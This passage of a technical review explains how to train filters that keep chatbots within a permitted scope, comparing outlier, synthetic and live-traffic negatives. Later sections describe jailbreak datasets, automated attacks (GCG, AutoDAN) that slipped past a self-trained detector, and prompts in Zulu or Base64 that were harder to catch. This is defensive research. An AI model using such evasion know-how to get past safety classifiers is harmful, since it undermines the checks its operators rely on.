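Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding more images from the same collection soon stops improving detection. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images, less than 0.1 per cent, worked almost as well as using the full collection.

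The variety of the outliers mattered more. CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with outliers from 10 of the CIFAR-100 classes had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.785. The area was 0.851 with 30 classes and 0.853 with 50, and adding more classes barely improved it. In the reverse test, a CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing from outliers that covered only the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10.

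Liznerski and colleagues also found that performance rose with the number of outlier classes, but one class was often enough for a good result. A network trained only to tell cars from beavers was fairly good at rejecting aeroplanes and cats. Their findings probably differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues because their tests allowed one kind of object instead of ten. A single compact class is easier to separate from everything else with one kind of negative.

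Outliers close to the allowed class are not always the most useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, as in hard negative mining, the detector improved on the hardest test negatives but became slightly worse at rejecting noise. Liznerski and colleagues found that when only one outlier was used in training, images with colours similar to the allowed class were often among the worst choices.

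### Mixtures of allowed examples

In *LORD*, Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) measured how much borrowed negatives help with kinds of input that the builder did not collect. They divided the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 into 12 known ones, four that supplied training negatives and four that appeared only in the test. They ran similar tests on faces and tried six types of classifier.

When the test included the same kinds of negatives as the training set, performance rose by up to 30%. The gains were usually smaller on kinds absent from training, and a nearest-neighbour classifier did worse on CIFAR-100 than it had without any negatives. Koch and colleagues call the first type of test biased and warn that its results are too optimistic for a system whose inputs will mostly be unfamiliar. They also found that using negatives only to tighten the boundaries of the known classes generally worked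 better than giving the negatives their own class, which supports Dhamija and colleagues.

They then replaced the borrowed negatives with mixup, a technique that blends two training examples. It takes the features of two examples from different known classes, x_i and x_j, and labels their mixture as unknown:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, with λ between 0.4 and 0.6

These mixtures worked at least as well as real negatives from the same dataset for one classifier, and about equally well for another. The nearest-neighbour classifier got worse, probably because a mixture of two classes can land in the middle of a third. If the tax firm mixed an income-tax question with a sales-tax question, the result might have the features of a legitimate payroll question. Koch and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding mixtures that fell too close to the centre of any known class. The nearest-neighbour classifier's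 AUROC then rose to as much as 3.4 percentage points above its original level.

Mixup takes almost no extra compute, but it needs at least two known classes, and every mixture lies between two allowed examples. It can fill the gaps between types of tax question, but it adds no examples of more distant topics, such as hockey.

### A direct test on language models

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested borrowed negatives on the tax firm's task of restricting a general chatbot to a few uses. They took most of their prompts from a public collection of language tasks and grouped the prompts into ten kinds, including summarising, sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and question answering. In each experiment they chose some kinds to accept and some to reject, and trained on 2,048 prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject.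 They measured rejection on new prompts of all ten kinds, so rejection of the kinds in the reject set can be compared with rejection of kinds that were absent from training.

They compared six methods:

- A system prompt tells the model which tasks it may do and to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." All the other methods also use this prompt.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to give correct answers to accepted prompts and the refusal to rejected ones.
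- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies, one of which it should prefer. For a rejected prompt, it should prefer the refusal.
- A probe is a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and decides whether to accept. It leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Circuit breakers change the model so that its activations stay the same on accepted prompts and become unrelated to their original values on rejected ones. The model then often produces the same few words over and over instead of an answer.
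- The last method applies fine-tuning and then circuit breakers.

In the hardest experiment, the model Mistral-7B had to accept six kinds of classification and writing tasks. The reject set contained only two kinds, math word problems and exercises in computing the output of a described function. The kinds missing from training were question answering and general requests, such as writing a recipe.

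| Method | Allowed prompts blocked | Sampled kinds rejected | Unsampled kinds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

A builder who tested the fine-tuned model only on the kinds of request in the reject set would see it reject 95% of the negatives and block 1% of the allowed prompts, and would probably release it. The model would then answer 72% of the requests of the other two kinds, which is worse than the 58% let through with the system prompt alone. Training on mathematics and function exercises seems to have taught the model to refuse those two tasks and made it more likely to answer everything else.

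The probe rejected 91% of the unsampled kinds, but it also blocked 19% of the allowed prompts. With similar results, the tax firm would refuse nearly one customer in five. Some of the probe's advantage may come from rejecting more prompts overall. That tendency cannot explain the result for circuit breakers, which blocked the same share of allowed prompts as the system prompt and rejected almost twice as many of the unsampled kinds.

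### When a more varied reject set helps

Yunis and colleagues also reversed the experiment, so that the model had to accept mathematics and function exercises, and the six classification and writing tasks formed the reject set. Fine-tuning rejected 52% of the unsampled kinds, up from 28%. The probe rejected 93% and blocked 4% of the allowed prompts. The more varied reject set may have helped, but the allowed class had also changed, and mathematics may be easier to recognise than a mixture of six language tasks.

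A better-controlled experiment kept sentiment analysis as the only accepted task and increased the number of kinds of prompt in the reject set, up to four. The reject set always had 2,048 prompts, so adding kinds left fewer examples of each. Fine-tuning became much better at rejecting kinds outside the set as more were added, while circuit breakers did relatively well when there were few. The probe did well throughout, although it sometimes blocked too many allowed prompts. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless varied negatives are hard to get.

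The density-ratio rule suggests why varied negatives help. If every negative is a mathematics problem, the model can reject them all by looking for numbers. Adding summaries, stories and offensive comments leaves few simple cues that cover every negative, so recognising the allowed task becomes the easier solution.

The number of prompts mattered less. In another experiment, with six kinds of prompt in the reject set, most methods worked well with as few as 128 rejected prompts, or about 21 of each kind. So the tax firm would probably gain more from a few dozen requests on each of many subjects than from thousands on one.

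The negatives have to include both near and distant examples. When Yunis and colleagues accepted only one summarising task, such as summarising news, all the trained methods learned to reject other summarising tasks if the reject set contained some. But when those were the only negatives, circuit breakers did very poorly at rejecting unrelated tasks, with or without fine-tuning first. Similarly, a tax filter trained only against accounting questions could admit a request for a poem.

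### Subjects instead of tasks

The kinds of prompt in these experiments differ in form as well as content, since a request to summarise an article looks nothing like a word problem. The tax firm has to distinguish subjects, and its customers may ask about tax and hockey in the same way. Delcourt and colleagues came closer to this problem in a small replication using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They allowed only questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and tested two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They counted a blocked question as a wrong answer, so a good filter should leave accuracy on STEM unchanged and reduce it to near zero on everything else.

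| Method | STEM, 3B model | Humanities, 3B model | STEM, 1B model | Humanities, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50.7% | 67.0% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Instruction to refuse | 47.6% | 51.5% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | 65.8% | 37.0% | 45.1% |
| Probe | 43.5% | 0.6% | 20.1% | 0.7% |

The probe blocked nearly all the humanities questions, and fine-tuning blocked few of them. But with the probe, the larger model lost about 14% of its correct STEM answers and the smaller one about 47%. Yunis and colleagues had also found that probes do poorly on small models, perhaps because these models represent the same information in fewer dimensions. The replication reports accuracy by subject but doesn't separate subjects that supplied negatives from those that did not, so it is better evidence of how much a probe reduces accuracy on the allowed class than of how well it handles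 unfamiliar subjects.

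## Negatives written by a language model

A firm that hasn't launched its chatbot has no logs to learn from, and a borrowed dataset covers subjects chosen for someone else's needs. The firm can instead ask a language model to write requests that its filter should reject. This is cheap, and the firm can ask for near misses that borrowed data lack, such as bookkeeping questions that sound like tax questions. The density of the negatives, q in the density-ratio rule, then depends on what the model tends to write.

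### An off-topic filter built before launch

In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) describe a filter they built for Singapore's Government Technology Agency without any user data. They first defined a user's prompt as "off-topic" if it is irrelevant to the scope stated in the chatbot's system prompt. They then listed edge cases, including very short or vague prompts, prompts in several languages and deliberate attempts to get around the scope.

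Next, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write system prompts, each with on-topic and off-topic user prompts. For variety, they changed the subject and style of the system prompts, the complexity of the user prompts and the sampling settings, and added random seed words to their instructions. GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs, balanced between on-topic and off-topic.

They used only about 17,000 of these pairs to train and validate two small classifiers. One, a bi-encoder, embeds the system prompt and the user prompt separately and then compares them. The other, a cross-encoder, processes both as a single text. Each can check more than 30 pairs a second on a modest graphics card.

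On 17,201 held-out pairs, both classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.99. The cross-encoder caught 99% of the off-topic prompts, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were off-topic. Cosine similarity between the two prompts' embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.89 and caught only 42% of the off-topic prompts at the chosen threshold.

### Results on other people's prompts

The held-out pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs. For a harder test, Chua and colleagues took prompts from outside collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks and paired each with a random system prompt. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is off-topic for a chatbot about healthcare policy, so the filter should reject it.

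| Source of the prompts to reject | Caught by the cross-encoder | Caught by the bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out GPT-4o pairs | 99% | 95% |
| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| Local harmful prompts | 74% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench | 68% | 82% |

The cross-encoder missed 1% of the off-topic prompts written by GPT-4o and between 17% and 32% of those from outside sources. Much of the difference is probably due to what GPT-4o tends to write. Its typical off-topic prompt is harmless, such as a request for a Python program or a remark about a hobby. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to avoid harmful content, and the model probably seldom writes the way people in one particular country do.

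Testing on another model's output doesn't reveal the problem. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 on pairs written by Gemini Pro 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These classifiers apparently handle off-topic prompts from different language models in much the same way, so a test on a second model's prompts should not count as independent evidence.

The cross-encoder scored slightly higher than the other classifier on synthetic pairs but 12 to 19 percentage points lower on every outside set. Both classifiers learned from the same pairs, so the difference must come from their designs and earlier training.

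Most of the outside sets contain almost nothing but harmful prompts, so a filter that rejected everything would score 100% on them. JailbreakBench also includes harmless prompts, and the cross-encoder's precision on it was 0.76. If the set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the filter flagged only about 21% of the harmless ones. A harmless prompt with a random system prompt is usually off-topic, so a good scope filter should have flagged most of them, unless Chua and colleagues chose matching system prompts. Harmless off-topic requests are the ones the tax firm mainly wants to stop.

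### Scope as an input

The filter reads the scope along with the request, so one filter can serve many chatbots. This should also help it generalise. A filter trained only for a tax assistant can learn to treat the word "simmer" as a sign that a request is off-topic. In data with many scopes, a question about simmering is on-topic for a cooking assistant and off-topic for a tax assistant, so the filter can't rely on the word alone and has to compare the request with the scope.

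The density-ratio rule shows what it would ideally learn. Suppose the builder makes off-topic pairs by shuffling, so that each system prompt S gets a user prompt U from a randomly chosen chatbot. The negatives then follow the overall distribution of user prompts, p(U), whatever S is, and the ideal filter ranks pairs by

p(U | S) / p(U)

This ratio is a request's share of requests within the scope divided by its share of all requests. If mileage questions make up 2% of requests to tax chatbots and 0.01% of all requests, their ratio is 200. If hockey questions make up 0.001% of requests to tax chatbots and 0.1% of all requests, their ratio is 0.01. Each scope's allowed requests serve as negatives for the other scopes, so the negatives are as varied as the scopes.

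Chua and colleagues did not shuffle the prompts. GPT-4o wrote the off-topic prompts for each system prompt, so if many of them were requests for Python programs, the classifier could learn to reject Python whatever the scope. They also didn't compare their filter with one trained on a single topic, so the case for better generalisation rests mainly on the argument above. They acknowledge that "off-topic" means little for a chatbot that may discuss anything, so the scope has to be definite.

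### Outliers written to order

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), Abbas, Azmat and colleagues compared synthetic outliers directly with real ones. They took classifiers that judge whether a text is toxic or harmful and added a third label for text outside the classifier's domain. Llama 3 70B wrote the synthetic outliers. To get outliers close to the allowed text, the researchers included allowed examples in the prompt. For distant outliers, the model first wrote a few examples, then used them as a guide for the rest.

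The table shows the share of real outliers admitted at a threshold that passes 95% of the allowed text. The third column gives the best result from four detectors trained without outliers.

| Allowed text | Outliers in the test | No outliers in training | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on news sites | Maths problems | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments on news sites | Python exercises | 81% | 0% | 0% |
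| Comments on news sites | Film reviews | 62% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Comments on news sites | Statements about social groups | 84% | 13% | 5% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 24% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Python exercises | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Exchanges about sex, drugs or weapons | 90% | 56% | 22% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Exchanges with discrimination or hate speech | 92% | 66% | 51% |

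Synthetic outliers worked as well as real ones for distant subjects but much worse for some close ones. Even with real outliers, half of the examples from those close subjects went undetected, so part of the difficulty is that the classes overlap.

These results apply when the builder knows what kind of negatives to ask for. Abbas and colleagues made a separate synthetic set for each test, so the detector tested on maths problems had trained on synthetic maths problems. They also tested detectors on kinds of text that were not in their training data. A detector trained only on synthetic statements about social groups admitted 41 percentage points more of the maths problems than one trained on real statements of that kind.

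Training on other kinds of outlier as well nearly closed the gap between the synthetic and real versions. On a test that combined statements, maths and Python, the synthetic version was 23.4 points worse at first, 3.8 points worse after both had also trained on maths, and 2.4 points worse after both had trained on Python too. Once it had trained on maths, the synthetic version admitted none of the Python exercises, even before it had trained on Python.

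### Human questions and machine-written negatives

Synthetic negatives cause a different problem when the allowed examples come from people. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built an off-topic filter for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They had 250 harmless queries from real users and needed off-topic ones. If a language model writes all the negatives, a filter can separate the two groups by recognising machine-written text, and it will then admit a customer's question about hockey because a person wrote it.

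Their method tries to remove this cue. It imitates generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, but uses language models for all three roles:

1. The generator reads the topic definition and some real queries, and writes off-topic queries.
2. The discriminator reads one real and one synthetic query, decides which is which and explains why.
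3. The optimizer uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, removing features that gave the synthetic queries away and encouraging those that fooled the discriminator.

Lakara and colleagues first let the discriminator's prompt change too, but it drifted from the task. Because every real query was harmless and every synthetic one broke the rules, the rewritten prompt had the discriminator look for harmful content instead of artificial language. They then kept the discriminator's prompt fixed.

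They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on the 250 real queries and 250 synthetic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries, 46 of them off-topic. Macro F1 is the average of the F-measures for the two classes. The first row of the table gives calculated scores for a filter that does nothing.

| Filter | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Admits everything | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-1B, no training | 0.44 | 0.77 |
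| GPT-5.2 with a written prompt | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-1B, negatives from one pass of the generator | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-1B, negatives from the full loop | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The two scores in the last row imply that the filter caught between 43% and 50% of the off-topic queries and blocked about 15% of the legitimate ones. The one-pass version caught a few off-topic queries at most, so the loop made a large difference, but the result is still far below the near-perfect scores on synthetic tests. The estimate is rough because there were only 46 off-topic queries, but it comes from real users of one company's product, which makes it more relevant to the tax firm than another synthetic test.

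### Written lists of permitted and restricted content

Anthropic uses synthetic data for a denylist, where the harmless class is the open-ended one. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. They began with a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted categories. The restricted categories cover acquiring, producing and delivering dangerous chemicals. The permitted categories include harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and harmless requests on other subjects, such as gardening advice. They also include harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because other safeguards handle those.

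A version of Claude that seldom refuses, because it was trained only to be helpful, writes requests for each category and answers them. Another prompted model removes any remaining refusals. The pipeline makes many versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known jailbreak techniques. Training also uses a separate pool of ordinary harmless text.

The first prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of transformation. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

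Including examples from the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though they also trained on the pool of ordinary text. Removing any of the list's three parts made the classifiers worse, so they benefited from both near and distant examples.

The average refusal rate doesn't show that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, whose science questions are much harder. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material, and larger classifiers did make fewer of these mistakes. Another cause may be that most of the permitted chemistry topics are household, industrial or school ones, so a generator working from that list would rarely write a harmless question at GPQA's level.

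The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), keeps the synthetic-data method and mainly changes the classifiers. An activation probe that takes little compute screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. Both stages assess the reply in the context of the request. In a month-long trial on production traffic that ended on January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the compute that a single large classifier would need to read every exchange.

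The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. They suggest that training data closer to real traffic, or synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary, could improve the classifiers further.

### What a generator rarely writes

All these pipelines take their negatives from a language model's output, which covers much less than everything that is not allowed. *CircuitSynth* (2026) calls the tendency to oversample frequent patterns "coverage collapse". One cause, according to *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), is that a model writing in hundreds of separate batches has no memory of the earlier ones, so it keeps returning to its most probable outputs. Raising the temperature makes less probable words more likely, but *Concept Attractors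 in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) reports that the output often remains limited in variety.

If a generator writes about a subject with probability r, the chance that n prompts contain no example of it is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Suppose GPT-4o writes a hockey question once in every 100,000 off-topic prompts. A million off-topic prompts would contain about ten. A training set of 17,000 pairs, half of them off-topic, would have a 92% chance of containing no hockey questions. The filter might still reject hockey because it resembles other sports, but nothing in the training data would ensure it. If a subject came up only once in every 100 million off-topic prompts, even a million of them would probably contain no example.

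Generated text can also differ from real text in its style and in the people it describes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open safety classifier, describes synthetic prompts as too clean and explicit, and notes that models tend to write longer prompts than requested. *Privasis* (2026), a large set of invented personal records, underrepresents East Asian, Latin American, Hispanic and Mestizo people compared with real populations.

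### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to give the generator a different starting point each time. In *Privasis*, semantic diversity dropped sharply when the researchers stopped specifying the type and format of each record. *Persona Generators* (2026) creates imaginary users meant to cover the full range of traits instead of the most typical ones. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) imitates real users' habits, such as leaving out final punctuation. *HaloGuard 1.0* starts from real prompts and copies their length and tone in both harmful and harmless examples, so style doesn't reveal the label.

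A builder can also optimise diversity directly. *VOYAGER* (Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues, 2025) uses determinantal point processes, which score a set of texts by the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two texts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair with similarity 0.9 scores 0.19 and one with similarity 0.1 scores 0.99. The resulting datasets were 1.5 to 3 times as diverse as those from common methods. But a diverse set can still leave out whole subjects that customers will ask about.

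*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) first divides the task into dimensions. A language model proposes the dimensions and lists possible values for each, and the generator then writes borderline examples for values drawn at random. As the number of values increased, the examples covered more of the test set and the filter became more accurate, but most of the gain came from the first increases.

Borderline examples are easy to mislabel, so Mazza and Levi also check the labels. One model generates an argument for the proposed label, and the example enters the training set only if two other models both agree with the label. In one comparison on human-curated test data, this raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.85. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples, accuracy was only 0.53. Some of what looks like poor coverage in a synthetic dataset may therefore be wrong labels.

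Using several generators should help if their habits differ. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open-source models to write risky prompts paired with similar harmless ones. However, Chua and colleagues trained a filter only on GPT-4o's prompts, and it handled prompts from three other model families almost perfectly. This suggests that extra generators add less variety than one would expect from their number. Changing the generator's instructions may matter more than changing the model.

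Counting examples by category can reveal some gaps. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its policy into 2,940 subcategories and varies the form of the request, the level of detail and the format within each. Its builders can count the examples for each combination and generate more where there are too few. The tax firm could do the same with a grid of subjects and writing styles. But this finds gaps only within the grid, and if a language model drew up the grid, it may omit the same subjects as the generator.

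None of these checks replaces a test on real requests. The best of Mazza and Levi's filters scored higher on synthetic test data than on human-curated data in three of four tasks. In detecting health advice, its accuracy was 0.99 on synthetic data and 0.89 on human-curated data. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a stricter synthetic test, which divides the themes, templates and phrases among training, validation, selection and test sets so that no item or paraphrase appears in more than one set. This stops a filter from scoring well by memorising templates, but a subject missing from the seed material is still missing from all four sets.

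## Negatives collected from live traffic

Once the tax firm launches its chatbot, it can find real off-topic requests in its logs instead of having to imagine them. But the logged requests are unlabeled, and most are probably about tax.

### A mixture without labels

Let p(x) again be the density of allowed requests, and let q(x) be the density of the off-topic requests that people actually send. Let π now be the share of live requests that are off-topic, rather than the share of negatives in a training set. The density of live traffic is then

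m(x) = (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x)

The firm has a sample from m and, from the tax questions it collected earlier, a sample from p. Learning a filter from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, which Bekker and Davis (2018) survey in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Dividing the formula by p(x) shows why it can work:

m(x) / p(x) = (1 − π) + π × q(x) / p(x)

The left side rises whenever q(x)/p(x) rises. An ideal classifier that separates known tax questions from unsorted traffic therefore ranks requests in the same order as one trained on correctly labelled off-topic requests. The firm can get this ranking without knowing π.

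It does need π to choose the threshold that makes the fewest errors. The simplest approach treats all the traffic as negative, but *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that this can lead to poor accuracy, especially when the unlabelled set contains many positives. Suppose 10% of requests are off-topic, and the firm trains on 10,000 known tax questions and 20,000 live requests. About 18,000 of the supposed negatives are then tax questions. Every kind of tax question appears more often among the negatives than among the positives, so the classifier that makes the fewest errors on these labels rejects everything.

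The correction is to accept x when the probability that it is allowed, (1 − π)p(x)/m(x), is above one half. If 10% of requests are off-topic, the filter should accept x when q(x) is less than 9 times p(x). If the firm overestimates the off-topic share at 40%, the cut-off falls to 3 times p(x), and the filter blocks some requests that have a 75% chance of being about tax. If the firm's estimate is 55% or more, the filter blocks everything. Underestimating does less harm here, since an estimate of zero only raises the cut-off from 9 to 11 times p(x).

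A wrong π also distorts the firm's estimate of its false accepts. If the filter admits a share T of allowed requests and a share F of off-topic ones, it admits a share A = (1 − π)T + πF of all traffic. The firm can count A in its logs and measure T on tax questions that it kept out of training, which gives

F = (A − (1 − π)T) / π

Suppose the filter admits 88% of all traffic and 95% of the known tax questions.

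| Assumed share of off-topic requests | Implied share of them admitted |
|---|---|
| 8% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 12% | 37% |

The same logs can therefore make the filter look good or poor, depending on a few percentage points in π.

### What the traffic cannot reveal

Traffic alone does not determine π. Suppose 10% of requests are off-topic, but half of those have exactly the same distribution as tax questions. The traffic then has the same distribution as traffic with 5% off-topic requests, and collecting more data would not distinguish the two. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this estimation problem ill-defined without further assumptions. One such assumption, irreducibility, is that the negative distribution is not a mixture that contains the positive one. People undermine this assumption when they disguise off-topic requests as tax questions.

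Most methods also assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of the allowed requests in the traffic. The firm might have collected its tax questions in spring, when customers file their returns. If customers ask about a new tax credit in autumn, those questions are common in the traffic but rare among the examples, just like off-topic requests, so the filter learns to reject them. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) found that making this assumption when it is false severely hurts performance, and says that it is often false in practice.

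Some methods look for reliable negatives and so don't need π. In one that Bekker and Davis describe, the builder hides some known positives in the unlabelled data as "spies" and trains a classifier with the whole mixture labelled as negative. Unlabelled examples that score lower than every spy become the negatives for a second classifier. This method should identify hockey questions as negatives, but bookkeeping questions would probably score among the spies, so the second classifier would get few negatives near the boundary.

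### Training on wild mixtures

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) presents WOODS, a method that trains a network to admit as little of the traffic as possible while blocking at most a fixed share of the known allowed examples, 5% in the experiments. The network must also still sort the known classes accurately. The cap on blocked examples keeps T high in the formula for A, so the network can reduce A substantially only by reducing F. WOODS doesn't need π as an input.

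Rare negatives still make learning harder. The proved bound on the detector's excess error on negatives contains a term proportional to 1/π, where π is the off-topic share of traffic. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the term becomes ten times as large for the same sample sizes.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues simulated live traffic by mixing CIFAR-100 images, the allowed class, with random web images. They compared WOODS with outlier exposure, which treated the entire mixture as outliers. The table shows the share of web images each method admitted at a threshold that passes 95% of the allowed images.

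| Share of negatives in the traffic | WOODS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 75% |
| 10% | 56% | 72% |
| 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 45% | 54% |
| 100% | 46% | 44% |

WOODS has an advantage only when the negatives are mixed with allowed images, which is the firm's situation.

The results depend much more on whether future negatives resemble current ones. When 10% of the traffic was negatives, WOODS admitted an average of 11.5% of the test negatives across five kinds of image if it had trained on traffic containing the same kind, and 54% if it had trained on random web images instead. For house numbers, the rate rose from 0.5% to 72%. If users of the tax chatbot switch from asking for poems to asking for Python scripts, last month's traffic may not help much.

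*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant-disease images, calls unlabelled wild data the most realistic assumption of any method it tested, but its wild data was also an artificial mixture. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used known outliers for validation, so a firm following their procedure would still have to label some off-topic requests.

### Errors that nobody reports

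Users supply a few labels, mostly for requests that the filter wrongly blocks. A customer whose tax question is blocked may complain or rephrase it. Someone whose off-topic request for a Python script gets through has no reason to tell the firm.

Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them off-topic, and the filter blocks 5% of the allowed requests and admits 20% of the off-topic ones. It makes 450 false rejects and 200 false accepts. If one in ten of the wrongly blocked customers complains, the firm learns of 45 false rejects and no false accepts. If it adds those 45 requests to its allowed examples and retrains, each correction pushes the filter towards admitting more requests.

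Someone has to audit the admitted traffic to find the false accepts. In this example, they make up 2.3% of the 8,750 admitted requests, and the rarer they are, the larger the audit has to be. Reading only the requests closest to the threshold would be quicker, but would miss the false accepts that scored far from it. Those that the audit finds can then serve as hard negatives in the next round of training.

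### Rejecting, labelling and adding classes

Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), describe a system that learns from what it rejects. Open-world recognition extends open-set recognition with a repeating cycle:

1. The system sorts inputs into known classes and rejects the rest as unknown.
2. People label the rejected inputs.
3. When a new class has enough examples, the system adds it to the known classes without retraining from scratch.

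An allowlist filter may need to admit or reject the new class. Reviewers at the tax firm might find a group of questions about the new tax credit and add it to the allowed class. They might also find a group about hockey, which would become a known unknown.

Bendale and Boult's algorithm represents each class by the average of its examples in a feature space. An input's score for a class falls with its distance from that average and reaches zero at a fixed distance. If the input scores zero for every class, the system rejects it. Adding a class only requires computing another average. In their largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown image classes, the algorithm did almost 74% better than a similar one that couldn't reject inputs.

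The experiments assumed perfect human labels in each round. Bendale and Boult warn that errors would compound if the system trained on its own test results instead. The cycle also sends only rejected inputs to the reviewers, so they never see a hockey question that the filter admits.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Because human labelling is expensive, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested in *JailbreaksOverTime* whether a detector could safely label its own training data. Their detector is a denylist filter for jailbreaks, but the dated prompts show how a filter's performance changes over time. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot users. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic, built from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day,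 the researchers made ten jailbreaks by combining templates with harmful requests, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes.

A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week, using labels from either humans or the previous week's detector. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when the detector blocks 1% of harmless prompts.

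| Human labels at the start | Weekly retraining | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% |
| One month | On human labels | 99.8% |
| One month | On its own labels | 99.8% |
| One month | On its own labels, most uncertain half only | 97.8% |
| One week | None | 98.0% |
| One week | On human labels | 99.8% |
| One week | On its own labels | 97.5% |

When the initial detector was good, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human ones. At a stricter threshold that blocked only 0.1% of harmless prompts, retraining on its own labels raised the catch rate from 95.8% to 99.7%. When the detector started with only a week of human labels, self-training at the 1% threshold did slightly worse than no retraining. Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about also removed the benefit, probably because it is most likely to mislabel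 those.

Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow drift. New jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the current detector to label them correctly. The small number of templates may have helped, since many test prompts repeated a template with a different harmful request. The self-trained detector handled sudden changes poorly, catching only 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were missing from its data.

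They added a second monitor to find such attacks by testing what a prompt does. If a reply seems harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small model. If the replies cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor flags the prompt.

Without any training, the monitor caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset it was worse than the retrained detector, catching 81.5% of jailbreak attempts while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. But it found about 43% of the jailbreaks that the detector had missed, and analysts could add those to the training data. The tax firm could do the same by checking replies for poems or computer code, which would reveal some false accepts even if no user complained.

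### Updating from a few examples

With weekly retraining, a new attack can spread for up to a week before the filter is updated. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates its filter after each unfamiliar prompt. The team developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. The filter uses a small language model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and flags a prompt as unfamiliar when its Mahalanobis distance from the training data is large. Each update uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

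In tests with ten kinds of jailbreak, the filter needed a median of two updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best performance on 50 other prompts of the same kind. Attacks that wrap a request in a fixed template took the fewest updates, while requests in Zulu or in Base64, a way of encoding text, took more.

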